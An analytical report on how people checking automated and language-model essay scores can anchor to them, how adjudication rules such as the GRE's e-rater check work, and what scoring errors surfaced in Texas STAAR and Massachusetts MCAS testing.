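The existing evidence doesn't separate the two effects. The senior English examiners in Vidal Rodeiro's study marked much less generously when they could see the original marks, but the study doesn't show whether any of this change in their overall standard lasted. Adoption could also be one reason Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists came to reject fewer of the AI's findings.

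If raters slowly adopted the machine's standard, the change would be hard to notice. Suppose a rater's blind standard starts half a point away from the machine's and moves 2% of the remaining distance each week. It would move 0.01 points in the first week, and after 50 weeks the gap would be 0.18 points. Over the year, the programme's reports would show human and machine scores agreeing more and more, and most managers would take that as good news.

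Raters who routinely check a machine that bunches scores in the middle could also start to bunch their own. Average severity might then stay the same while the best essays lost points and the worst gained them, so a model like Uto's would not detect the change. Trend scoring could detect it if the programme had kept essays that people scored before the machine was introduced. Raters would score those essays again without seeing any machine scores, and the programme would compare both the spread and the average with those of the original scores.

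### Engines trained on scores they have influenced

A programme may retrain its engine when it introduces new questions or when students begin to write differently. If the raters who supply the training scores could see the old engine's scores, the new engine's training data will contain some of the old engine's errors.

Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used data from a large writing assessment to study how problems in raters' scores pass to scoring engines. They found that an engine might reproduce effects such as severity or overuse of middle scores if the scores it was trained on showed them. The anchoring studies show influence in the opposite direction, from visible scores to raters. Together, these findings imply a feedback loop, though they don't show how strong it is in practice.

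The anchoring model can show how the loop would work. Let mₙ be the average error of the nth engine, b the raters' average error when they read blind, w the anchoring weight and e a new error that each round of training adds. Then

mₙ₊₁ = (1 − w)b + w·mₙ + e

Suppose blind raters are right on average (b = 0) and each round of training adds 0.1 points to the engine's scores, perhaps because the engine gives too much weight to length. The first engine is trained on blind scores, and each later engine is trained on scores from raters who saw the previous engine's scores.

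| Anchoring weight | First engine's error | After one retraining | After three retrainings | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind raters) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1 (raters copy) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | No limit |

As long as raters keep some independent judgment, the error settles at e/(1 − w). A weight of two thirds makes it three times as large as it would be with blind raters. Vidal Rodeiro's senior examiners moved about two thirds of the way on a typical script. The English seniors' average generosity moved about four fifths of the way to the original standard, and a weight of that size would make the error five times as large.

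The loop would also bunch scores even more closely around the average. Suppose an engine trained on blind scores keeps 80% of each essay's distance from the average, so that an essay two points above average gets a score 1.6 points above. If raters move two thirds of the way to the engine's scores and the programme never rescales the scores to restore their spread, later engines will eventually keep only 57% of the distance. The same essay would then score about 1.1 points above average.

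This calculation assumes that the raters' blind standard doesn't change. If they gradually adopt the engine's standard, b changes too, and even new blind readings won't fully correct the engine. Older essays, scored before the engine was introduced, would then be the safest reference.

A programme can avoid the loop in the table by training only on blind scores. The TOEFL technical manual doesn't say whether ETS does this.

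### When the machine changes

A testing programme that runs its own scoring engine can leave it unchanged for years. People who use a commercial language model often have less control, because the company can update or withdraw it, and the scoring standard can then change suddenly.

Sunkavalli (2026) measured how much this matters in *LLM Judges as Raters* by having 12 language models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study also included 1,400 English essays. The 12 models allowed five comparisons between older and newer versions. The table shows how the average score for the same Portuguese essays changed, along with two measures of agreement with human scores.

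| Change of model | Shift in average score | Correlation with human scores | QWK with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

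Every update moved the scores by more than chance could explain. The largest shift was 13% of the scale. When two trained people scored each of the English essays, their average scores differed by only about 1% of the scale.

Correlation is a poor way to detect a shift in standards. It measures whether two scorers rank essays in a similar order, so it doesn't change when one of them lowers every score by 133 points. After the update to Sonnet 4.6, the correlation with human scores rose slightly, although the new version was much harsher. QWK fell, but a lower QWK doesn't show whether the model became harsher, more generous or just less consistent.

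Re-scoring a fixed set of essays, which is essentially trend scoring for machines, works better. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays would usually detect four of the five shifts. The number needed depends on how much the score changes vary from essay to essay, and their standard deviation ranged from 47 to 104 points across updates. Even at 104, the standard error with 20 essays is 23 points, so a 133-point shift is easy to detect. The 19-point shift is much harder to detect because the standard error would be at least 10.5 points, and Sunkavalli estimates that it would take about 100 essays.

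Comparing each version with human scores on 100 essays removed nearly all of the false 133-point decline. But individual scores remained unreliable. Across the models, correcting the average this way reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. One of the 12 models also became unavailable during the study, so users may not be able to stay with an old version.

People who check a machine's scores can pass on to students part of any change in its scoring. If a lecturer moves two thirds of the way towards the score on the screen, an update that makes the machine 133 points harsher will lower the final scores by about 89 points, even though neither the students nor the rubric has changed. The average gap between the lecturer's scores and the machine's will change by only 44 points. To find out whether the machine's scoring or the lecturer's has changed, both would have to score the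 same old essays again, and the lecturer would have to do it without seeing the machine's scores.

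## What do adjudication rules catch, and what do they miss?

Adjudication rules catch errors that make two scores disagree but miss errors that both scorers make. If raters start to follow the machine, these shared errors become more common while the programme's quality figures improve. The rule ETS designed for the GRE is the best documented, because ETS also published the studies behind it.

### The GRE's check-score rule

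Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, collected those studies. As they and Ramineni and colleagues describe it, the rule works like this:

1. A rater gives the essay a score from 0 to 6.
2. ETS's engine, e-rater, scores the same essay in the background.
3. If the two scores are within half a point of each other, the rater's score is final.
4. If they are further apart, a second person reads the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.
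5. If the two people differ by more than a point, another person reads the essay.

Suppose the first rater gives an essay a 4. If e-rater's score is 4.3, the 4 stands. If it is 4.8, the essay goes to a second reader, and if that reader gives a 5, the essay's score is the average of the two human scores, 4.5. E-rater's score affects who reads the essay but is not included in the average. PowerScore, a test-preparation company, said that under 5% of cases need a third or fourth person.

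E-rater also flags essays that it may not be able to score properly, such as very repetitive ones. In trials, these flags picked out at least 93% of the essays that people had given a zero. An early version flagged essays of more than 800 words as too long, but 74% of argument essays of 800 to 1,000 words had the top score, so ETS raised the limit to 1,000.

It isn't clear whether the GRE still uses the check-score rule in 2026. ETS's *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) states that essays receive a score from e-rater, but it gives no threshold and doesn't mention a second reader or averaging. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, a page for test takers, is equally vague.

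Two test-preparation companies describe a different rule. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?* and Inspira Advantage (2026), ETS averages the human and machine scores if they closely agree, and otherwise averages two human scores. Under that rule, e-rater's score would contribute to the reported score. PrepScholar's account is old, since it describes two essays and the GRE has had only one since September 2023, but Inspira Advantage's dates from April 2026. ETS has probably changed the rule, although its current documents don't confirm this.

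If "closely agree" still means within half a point, averaging can't move an essay's score by more than a quarter of a point. The same essays would go to a second reader as before, so the new rule would miss the same shared errors.

### Why half a point?

ETS wanted to know whether e-rater could replace one of the two human raters who scored each essay. Ramineni and colleagues tested it on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007 that already had two human scores. Test takers at the time wrote an "issue" essay, giving an opinion, and an "argument" essay, criticising someone else's reasoning.

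The GRE allowed two human raters to differ by up to a point before it called in a third. For e-rater, ETS chose a limit of half a point because at that limit no demographic group's scores differed enough to raise concern. ETS expected the stricter limit to require a second human reading for 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays, but the rule still saved more than half of the second readings that ETS had been paying for.

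An earlier version of the check needed far fewer second ratings. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes a test in which only about 15% of ratings led to a second one. The test used 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing section twice. Bridgeman applied several scoring methods to one sitting and checked how closely each came to the person's score from the other sitting, which was based on at least four human ratings.

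| Scoring method for each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One rater, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two raters | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One rater combined with e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

On the half-point measure, the check produced about 70% of the improvement a second rater would have, with a small fraction of the extra reading. The differences are modest, partly because people write better on some days than on others. The comparison also can't detect errors that all the scorers share, such as a preference for long essays, because those errors affect both sittings alike.

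Ramineni and colleagues also compared the scores with measures that don't depend on essay raters. The check-score results correlated at 0.62 with GRE verbal scores, the same as all-human scores did, and at 0.22 with undergraduate grades, compared with 0.20 for all-human scores. These comparisons are useful because raters can't raise the correlations just by agreeing with e-rater.

In Bridgeman's test, the best method was to combine the rater's score with e-rater's. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) made a fuller case for this contributory scoring in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, using six samples of essays and six ways of calculating the score. Under the check-score rule, more than half of essays keep one person's score, along with that person's random error. If a rater gives a 4 and e-rater a 3.6, the essay gets a 4, even though e-rater's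 score suggests it is slightly weaker. A contributory score uses that information, but it also adds e-rater's biases.

### When the engine favors one group

ETS chose a check score because of those biases. In one of the studies Wendler and Bridgeman collected, e-rater gave issue essays from mainland China an average of 3.74, while human raters gave them 3.29. On argument essays, e-rater gave African American test takers about 3.1, and human raters gave them 3.3.

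ETS researchers suspected that coaching schools in mainland China were encouraging students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text. Human raters mark such passages down if they are off topic, but e-rater couldn't recognise them. The gap between e-rater and human scores was much smaller for test takers from Taiwan, which suggests that first language wasn't the cause. In a later study, five experts re-scored the essays on which e-rater and the original raters had differed most. They found that e-rater penalised language errors too lightly, gave too much weight to length and sometimes gave too little to content.

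Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, conclude that the check-score rule kept these differences from harming anyone's reported score. But an engine can affect results even if its score never counts, because it helps determine which human errors get a second reading.

Suppose an essay deserves a 3 but the rater gives it a 4 or a 2. An unbiased engine's scores for such essays average 3.0, while a generous engine's average 3.45, which matches the gap for mainland China. Assume both engines' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how often the rater's wrong score would stand.

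| Engine and limit | Score of 4 (too high) stands | Score of 2 (too low) stands |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased engine, half-point limit | 16% | 16% |
| Generous engine, half-point limit | 44% | 3% |
| Unbiased engine, one-point limit | 50% | 50% |
| Generous engine, one-point limit | 82% | 18% |

Most of the errors that adjudication misses favor the student when the engine scores too high and hurt the student when it scores too low. The half-point limit lets fewer errors through and reduces this imbalance, which may explain why ETS needed a stricter limit for e-rater than for two human raters.

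In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the engine to imitate the effect of training it on weaker test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before. The likely reason is that a biased engine's scores differ from raters' scores more often, so more essays get two human readings.

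This safeguard depends on raters not seeing the engine's scores. If the gap between rater and engine usually exceeds the half-point limit on 44% of essays, and the gaps follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.65 points. An engine that scored every essay 0.4 points too high would raise that share to about 52%. But if raters saw the engine's scores and moved their own two thirds of the way towards them, only about 5% of essays would exceed the limit. Most of the engine's bias would then pass into the final scores, and the programme would spend less on second readings.

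Blind raters may also help with essays written by AI. ETS found that human raters scored AI-generated essays lower than e-rater did, so a rule that flags disagreement should send some of these essays to a second reader.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

When two readers disagree, a programme can average all the scores, keep the closest pair, or let a third reader or a senior expert overrule the first two. According to Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, the GRE averaged the two closest scores when it used a third reader.

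Johnson and colleagues (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, compared four common methods. They found that some produced higher reliability than others, and that the choice of method could change how many essays passed. They also warned that some methods may inflate reliability. This could happen if a programme discards the score that doesn't fit and then reports how well the remaining scores agree.

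Averaging the two closest scores can be surprisingly inaccurate. Suppose each reader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, independent of other readers' errors, and the first two readers differ by more than a point.

| How the programme settles the score | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average the first two scores, with no third reading | 0.42 |
| Average all three scores | 0.35 |
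| Average the closest pair | 0.58 |
| Use only the third reader's score | 0.60 |
| Use only an expert's score, if the expert's typical error is 0.3 | 0.30 |

When two equally good readers disagree, the true score probably lies somewhere between their scores. If they give a 2 and a 5 and a third reader gives a 4, the best estimate is the average of all three, 3.7. Averaging only the two closest scores gives 4.5, because it discards the 2. Averaging the first two scores gives 3.5, which is closer to the best estimate, so in this example the programme would do better to use that average and save the cost of the third reading.

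Averaging the closest pair of scores works better than averaging all three if disagreements usually come from blunders. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, but the second of three readers misses a page, and the scores are 4, 1 and 4. The closest pair averages 4, while all three average 3. A programme needs to know why its readers disagree before it can choose the best rule.

Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, tested several adjudication rules on school essays from Pennsylvania. Two separate teams of three raters scored every essay on five aspects of writing. Because the third raters had already scored every essay, Hill could apply any rule afterwards and see whether it brought the two teams' results closer together.

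| | No third reading | Third reading after any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that needed a third reading | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the two teams' scores | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference between teams, out of 40 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Essays that one team passed and the other failed | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Third readings for 79% of essays barely improved agreement between the teams. The share of essays on which the teams came within two points of each other rose from 56% without adjudication to 68% with it. But the adjudication rule also made nearly all the totals even numbers, and when Hill rounded the totals without adjudication up to even numbers, their agreement rose from 56% to 64%.

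The totals were even numbers because the rule nearly always left two matching scores for each aspect of writing. Forcing the scores to match loses the information in small disagreements, as Ofqual's reviews did when they discarded small mark changes.

Hill then tried re-reading only essays near the pass mark. When students' results depended on three essays, between none and 28% of essays went to a third reader, depending on the rule, but under every rule the two teams still disagreed about whether to pass 146 to 150 of the 1,719 students. Among the rules that used third readings, the one with the fewest required them for 7% of essays. Under that rule, readers re-read only the work of students who had narrowly failed, and the two highest scores for each essay counted. This could correct only errors that had hurt students, because nobody re-read the work of those who had narrowly passed.

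Agreement between raters can also hide an unusual result. Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, studied the third-rater rule for the Test of Spoken English. They found that it often missed unusual ratings and wasn't enough on its own to monitor quality. They recommended adding a check that flags sets of ratings that are unlikely under a statistical model. In an example from the slides *Approach to Score Resolution in Performance Assessments*, two raters agreed on every aspect of a performance after their disagreements were resolved, but the resolved scores fitted such a model less well than the original ones.

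Many state testing programmes have a second rater score only 10% to 20% of responses. Palermo argues in *The Quest for Consistency* that correcting disagreements only in this group is unfair. If two students write equally good answers and a rater gives both a 0, a second reading may raise one student's score while the other student's answer is never reread. Palermo recommends giving every response the same treatment and using seeded essays to check raters' accuracy.

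### Do adjudicators see the earlier scores?

Published descriptions of the GRE rule don't say whether the second reader can see the first rater's score. Monaghan and Bridgeman write that the second reader gets the essay to check whether something like fatigue affected the first rater or something in the essay misled e-rater. This suggests that the second reader at least knows the scores disagreed.

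Because the programme averages the two human scores, a second reader who is drawn towards the first score does little to correct the error that may have triggered the second reading. The same is true of double marking in British exams.

Hill's third raters couldn't have been influenced in this way, because they scored every essay whether or not the first two had agreed. His results therefore show what adjudication can achieve when the third reading is separate. A supervisor who sees a 3 and a 5 before choosing a score may settle on a 4 without forming an independent view.

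Even when the earlier scores are hidden, adjudicators who receive only disputed essays know that those scores conflicted, although they don't know which was higher.

### Ten thousand essays

An example shows what happens to adjudication when raters stop judging independently. Suppose a machine and a rater score the same 10,000 essays, and each gets 10% of them wrong. Their errors are independent, and when both are wrong about an essay, they give it the same wrong score. If their scores differ, the essay goes to a second reader, who always scores it correctly.

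| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater right | 8,100 | 900 |
| Rater wrong | 900 | 100 |

The rater and the machine agree on 8,200 essays, or 82%. The other 1,800 go to a second reader, who corrects them. Adjudication misses the 100 essays that the rater and the machine both misjudged.

Now suppose the rater can see the machine's scores and adopts them on half the essays. On those 5,000, the two scores always agree, and all 500 of the machine's errors pass. On the other 5,000, the check works as before, with 900 disagreements and 50 shared errors. Agreement rises to 91% and second readings fall by half, but 550 wrong scores now pass.

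| Share of essays on which the rater copies | Agreement | Second readings | Wrong scores that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1,800 | 100 |
| A quarter | 86.5% | 1,350 | 325 |
| Half | 91% | 900 | 550 |
| Three quarters | 95.5% | 450 | 775 |
| All | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |

The programme lets one more wrong score through for each pair of second readings it saves. Its managers would see the savings and the rising agreement but not the wrong scores, because a rule triggered by disagreement can't detect errors that both scorers make.

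The rater's overall accuracy doesn't change either. A rater who copies half the machine's scores is still wrong on 1,000 essays, because the machine and the rater are equally accurate. But copying changes which essays the rater gets wrong. When the machine is wrong, an independent rater is also wrong 10% of the time, while the rater who copies half the scores is wrong 55% of the time. The programme would have to look specifically at essays the machine got wrong to notice this.

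Second readers in real programmes also make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of the essays they receive and their score is final, 280 wrong scores remain when the rater scores independently and 640 when the rater copies the machine's score half the time.

Blind raters, who can't copy the machine, would produce exactly the same totals if their errors correlated with the machine's at 0.5, as they might if the machine had learned the raters' habits. To find these shared errors, a programme needs a standard that comes from neither the raters nor the machine, such as scores that experts have agreed on after careful discussion.

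Agreement figures can also be hard to interpret because programmes don't always explain how they calculate them. ETS's guide for 2025 reports that two ratings of a GRE essay agree about 97% of the time and differ by one point about 2% of the time. If the 97% were exact matches between whole-number scores with a standard deviation of 0.9, the two ratings would correlate at about 0.96. In one of the studies Wendler and Bridgeman collected, two human scores for GRE issue essays correlated at only 0.74.

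The 97% figure may count near matches as agreement, or it may not describe two separate human readings. It doesn't mean that 97% of scores are right.

### Do raters learn to match the machine?

Programmes often judge raters by how well their scores agree with someone else's. The Center for Assessment describes programmes that compare raters' scores on seeded essays with experts' scores, then retrain raters, re-score their work or dismiss them if agreement is too low. This gives raters a good reason to predict the experts' scores, and judging them by their agreement with a machine would give them the same reason to predict the machine's.

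There seems to be no direct evidence that essay raters do this. The closest evidence comes from England's 2008 writing test, where markers whose jobs depended on the quality checks moved closer to the expert panel's marks on one of the two tasks. They may have adapted to the standard their employer judged them by, or they may have improved with practice.

The rest is plausible conjecture. A rater who can't decide between a 4 and a 5 might have noticed that the machine gives a 4 to 70% of similar essays. Choosing the 4 would match the machine's score 70% of the time, and choosing the 5 would match it at most 30% of the time. The rater could settle every close call this way without ever giving a score that seemed wrong.

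To predict the machine's scores, raters would have to learn how it scores essays. Raters who see its score on every essay have plenty of opportunity to do so. Under a hidden check, how much they could learn would depend on the feedback they got. They would learn little from a monthly count of disagreements, but a great deal from a list of the disputed essays with the machine's scores.

Blind reading wouldn't solve this problem. A rater who had learned to predict the machine's scores would still be independent in the strict sense, because changing the machine's score on a particular essay wouldn't change the rater's. But the rater would repeat the machine's predictable errors, so the check would miss them.

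An experiment could test whether this happens. One group of raters would get feedback on how well they matched the machine, and another on how well they matched experts. Both groups would then score essays that the machine had scored wrongly, without seeing any earlier scores. If the first group made the machine's errors more often, the feedback would be the likely cause.

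## What has happened where the machine scores first and people check a share?

When people have checked a share of machine-scored school essays, they have found the scores about right on average, but such checks can miss serious errors in individual scores. In Massachusetts in 2025, a teacher noticed a fault that the state's 10% human check hadn't revealed. In Texas in 2026, more than 13,300 reading scores were raised after schools asked for people to rescore the answers, though this is weaker evidence against the machine than it looks.

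Texas began using a scoring engine in December 2023, after redesigning its STAAR school tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports the state education agency's estimate that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In 2024 The Texas Tribune reported that the agency would need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000. The Austin Chronicle reports a larger cut, of almost 10,000 from about 15,000.

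### Which answers reach a person

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers from the reading and English tests. An automated engine scored all of them, then people scored 28.2%, and their scores replaced the engine's.

| Why the answer went to a person | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Engine had low confidence in its score | 16.3% | 16.5% |
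| Unusual wording or scores | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Total | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The confidence figure comes from a separate statistical model, which predicts whether a person would give the same score as the engine. The agency sends the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence to people. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), these answers are often on the border between two scores. The share sent to people was higher in 2024 because the agency retrained the engine just after testing ended and scored everything again. An answer went to a person if either version of the engine had scored it with low confidence.

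The people who score these answers don't see the engine's score. Two of them read every essay, and an expert steps in if their scores for either of the two traits differ by more than a point. The agency retrains the engine on the human scores from the random check, which would create a feedback loop if the scorers had seen the engine's scores. The Texas case therefore shows how much a partial check catches when the checkers are independent, but not whether people who check a machine start to follow it.

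The random check seems to leave out essays that get an automatic zero, so no person reads them. In 2024, about 10% of essays got one, mostly because they had eight words or fewer (4.7%) or because at least 80% of the text matched the reading passage, question or directions (3.9%). The check covered 9.0% of all essays, which is what a 10% sample of the other essays would give. In third grade, where nearly 16% of essays got an automatic zero, it covered only 8.5%. Most of the automatic zeros are probably right, but if one of the rules gave zeros wrongly, people inside the scoring system would have little chance of noticing.

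### What the random check found

The engine's score matched the final human score on 87.1% of the randomly chosen short answers, while two people matched each other 84.8% of the time. The agency also compared results by sex, ethnicity, family income and English proficiency. The engine met its targets except on one short-answer question, where exact agreement fell slightly below target for boys and for students still learning English.

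Agreement was lower on essays, which get up to 6 points for ideas and up to 4 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. The engine and the human scorers gave the same score to 49% to 61% of essays, depending on the grade and trait. They differed by two points or more on 7% to 13%. Their average scores were close, and QWK ranged from 0.81 to 0.92.

These figures give a rough baseline for the rescoring dispute. The human and engine scores for ideas differed on about 46% of randomly chosen essays, and the human score was higher in roughly half of those cases. So if people rescored ordinary essays that the engine had scored, probably about a fifth or a quarter would gain points for ideas, even though the engine was not too harsh on average.

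### Why so many rescored answers gain points

A parent or school district can pay to have a person score an answer again. The fee was $50 in 2025, and the agency waives it if the score changes. Rescoring can't lower the score.

| Spring tests | Requests to rescore reading answers | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July | about 28% |
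| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | about 21% |

The counts may not all use the same unit. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that Dallas alone had asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers the year before, more than the statewide total for spring 2024. Dallas may have counted separate answers, or included other subjects or test dates.

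Requests tripled while the share that succeeded fell, as would happen if districts had started sending in weaker cases. The growth in requests therefore doesn't show that scoring got worse. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to press coverage and to superintendents talking to each other.

Districts also choose which answers to send for rescoring. Suppose that 1,000 essays all deserve a 6, and that any reader, human or machine, gives a quarter of them a 5, half of them a 6 and a quarter of them a 7. Districts ask for a rescore of the 250 essays that got a 5. A second reader who is no better than the first will raise three quarters of them, because most readings of such an essay come out above 5. Nobody sends in the 250 that got a 7, so the average rises from 6.0, which was correct, to 6.25.

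The agency made part of this argument to Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district in West Texas, where about 37% of 79 rescored tests gained points. An official wrote to her that districts usually submit tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of changing, and that judgments of writing vary no matter who makes them. Rinehart accepted that judgments vary, but objected that the state's A–F ratings of schools, which depend heavily on these tests, don't allow for it.

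A Texas court was also unconvinced by the rescoring figures. A group of districts sued the state's education commissioner in 2024, partly over automated scoring, and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the machine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

The agency's preferred statistic is no better as a measure of accuracy. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that the state changed the scores on fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the 2026 reading tests. But more than 3.2 million students took those tests and there were only 64,489 rescoring requests, so the figure mainly reflects how few people asked. The random check, which doesn't depend on requests, found a far higher rate of disagreement in 2024.

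### Did the machine make more of the errors?

Of the scores that rose in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people had given 42%. The engine's share of the raised scores is smaller than its share of all scoring, if it alone scores about three quarters of answers. But people score the hardest answers, so this doesn't show that the engine is more accurate. In 2024, two people gave the same score to 84.8% of randomly chosen short answers but only 78.9% of those on which the engine had low confidence.

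A fair comparison would also require knowing who first scored the answers that schools sent in. The table shows how much this matters, assuming each request covers one score.

| Share of submitted answers first scored by the engine | Engine's scores that rose | Human scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 16% | 35% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

Any of these rows could be true. Schools have the most reason to challenge scores that look slightly too low, and borderline answers tend to go to people, so the engine's share of the submitted answers may well be below 75%. But districts that distrust the engine may have looked for answers it had scored, which would raise its share. The agency must know the split, since it knows whether a person or the engine first gave each score that rose. Publishing the split would show whether human or engine scores were more likely to rise, though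 not which were more accurate.

The first complaint about the engine has the same weakness. *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, reports that about eight in ten answers on one high school English test got a zero in the first round of machine scoring, in the autumn, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people scored everything. But many students who take the test in the autumn are there because they did badly in the spring, so the comparison can't show whether the engine scored more harshly or the students wrote less well.

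### Third grade in 2025

The third-grade results are harder to attribute to chance and selection. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted gained points, compared with 28% across all grades.

Something probably went wrong with third-grade scoring that year. Careful selection could produce a high success rate, but it should do so in other grades too, and gaps of four points are much larger than the usual differences between two readers. The published figures don't show whether the engine or people had scored those tests.

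The 2024 random check had found a milder problem in the same grade. The engine gave third-grade essays an average of 1.39 out of 4 for conventions, while people gave them 1.54. Relative to the spread of scores, this was the largest gap for any essay trait. People gave full marks to 16% of the essays and the engine to 9%. The difference was within the agency's tolerance, and a gap of 0.15 points can't explain jumps of four points. The automatic zeros don't look like a good explanation either, since a person would be unlikely to give four points to an eight-word essay.

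The agency told the Austin Chronicle that it watches for such problems, and that if an engine doesn't reproduce human scores well enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer. David DeMatthews, an education policy professor at the University of Texas, doesn't regard the rescoring results as decisive evidence against the engine. He is more worried about whether the monitoring will last, and told the newspaper that "people stop checking."

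### A larger correction that did not involve the engine

The biggest known correction of 2026 came from the agency's own annual review. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that about 27,200 students gained credit after experts rescored some of their answers by hand. That was 1.7% of the more than 1.6 million exams reviewed. Nine schools and five districts moved up a rating.

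The agency says that its scoring engine graded none of the answers in question. The engine scores only longer answers, and these were "text entry" responses, in which a student types a number, a word or a short phrase.

The review raised the scores of about twice as many students as all the schools' requests did that year, and a student could benefit without a teacher noticing an error or a district paying a fee. Expert review is most efficient when one mistake affects many students in the same way, which can easily happen when answers are a few words long. Essays are harder to correct in bulk because no two are the same.

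### The Massachusetts error

Massachusetts also uses software to give most school essays their first score. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, people read 10% of the essays from grades 3 to 8 as a check. In grade 10, every essay gets one machine score and one human score.

In the summer of 2025, the state sent schools preliminary results and gave them time to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some scores didn't fit the students' essays and told the principal and district leaders. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, describes three essays that Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reviewed. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received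 a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

The state's testing contractor, Cognia, traced the errors to a temporary technical fault. The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 145 districts. That is an average of nearly ten per district, although the report gives an average of one or two students. Cognia rescored the affected essays, and the state said the problem was over by early August.

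If the human check picked essays at random, people would have read about 140 of the 1,400 faulty ones. The state hasn't explained why no one raised an alarm. The check may have happened before the fault occurred, or people may have corrected the essays they read without anyone looking for a pattern.

The faulty essays would also have been hard to detect from an overall agreement rate. They made up about 0.19% of all essays, so a 10% check, covering 75,000 essays, would have included roughly 140 of them. If around one essay in ten had a gap of two points or more for ordinary reasons, as in Texas, the same sample would have contained about 7,500 other large disagreements.

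Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% might be too small a share for people to read. Reading 20% would have corrected twice as many of the faulty essays, but they would still have made up 0.19% of the sample, and the overall agreement rate would have been just as high. Investigating the largest gaps one by one might have worked better, since ordinary disagreement rarely explains why a person would give a six where the machine gave a zero. Calculating a separate agreement rate for each day or batch might also have helped. If the fault had affected a single batch of 5,000 essays, 28% of the essays that people checked from that batch would have had wrong scores.

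### Complaints as a check

The Lowell teacher had advantages that a scorer checking a random sample lacks. A teacher knows how a student usually writes, so a zero for a capable student is surprising even before anyone rereads the essay. Someone who reads hundreds of strangers' essays doesn't know what score to expect from each writer. A teacher also has only one class's scores to look at, and cares about each of them.

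Knowing the student can also mislead a teacher, who may give an essay credit for what the student did in class. Teachers are also far more likely to question a low score than a high one, so an engine that scored some essays too generously could run for years without a complaint. A random check would be equally likely to catch errors in either direction.

Scores that are too low do not always draw complaints. The Massachusetts fault affected students in 145 districts, but the only complaint in the Boston.com account came from Lowell. That one complaint was enough because the contractor could trace the fault and find the other affected essays. In Texas, a successful request normally corrects one student's score and does not change the scores of similar essays.

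The Texas fee also limits which scores get rechecked. At the 2026 success rate and a fee of $50, a district would pay about $190 in fees for every score it got raised. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 rescored tests gained points, and seven students went from failing to passing. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked $50 themselves. The district took that risk for them. Wrong scores are just as likely in districts that don't, but are less likely to be corrected.

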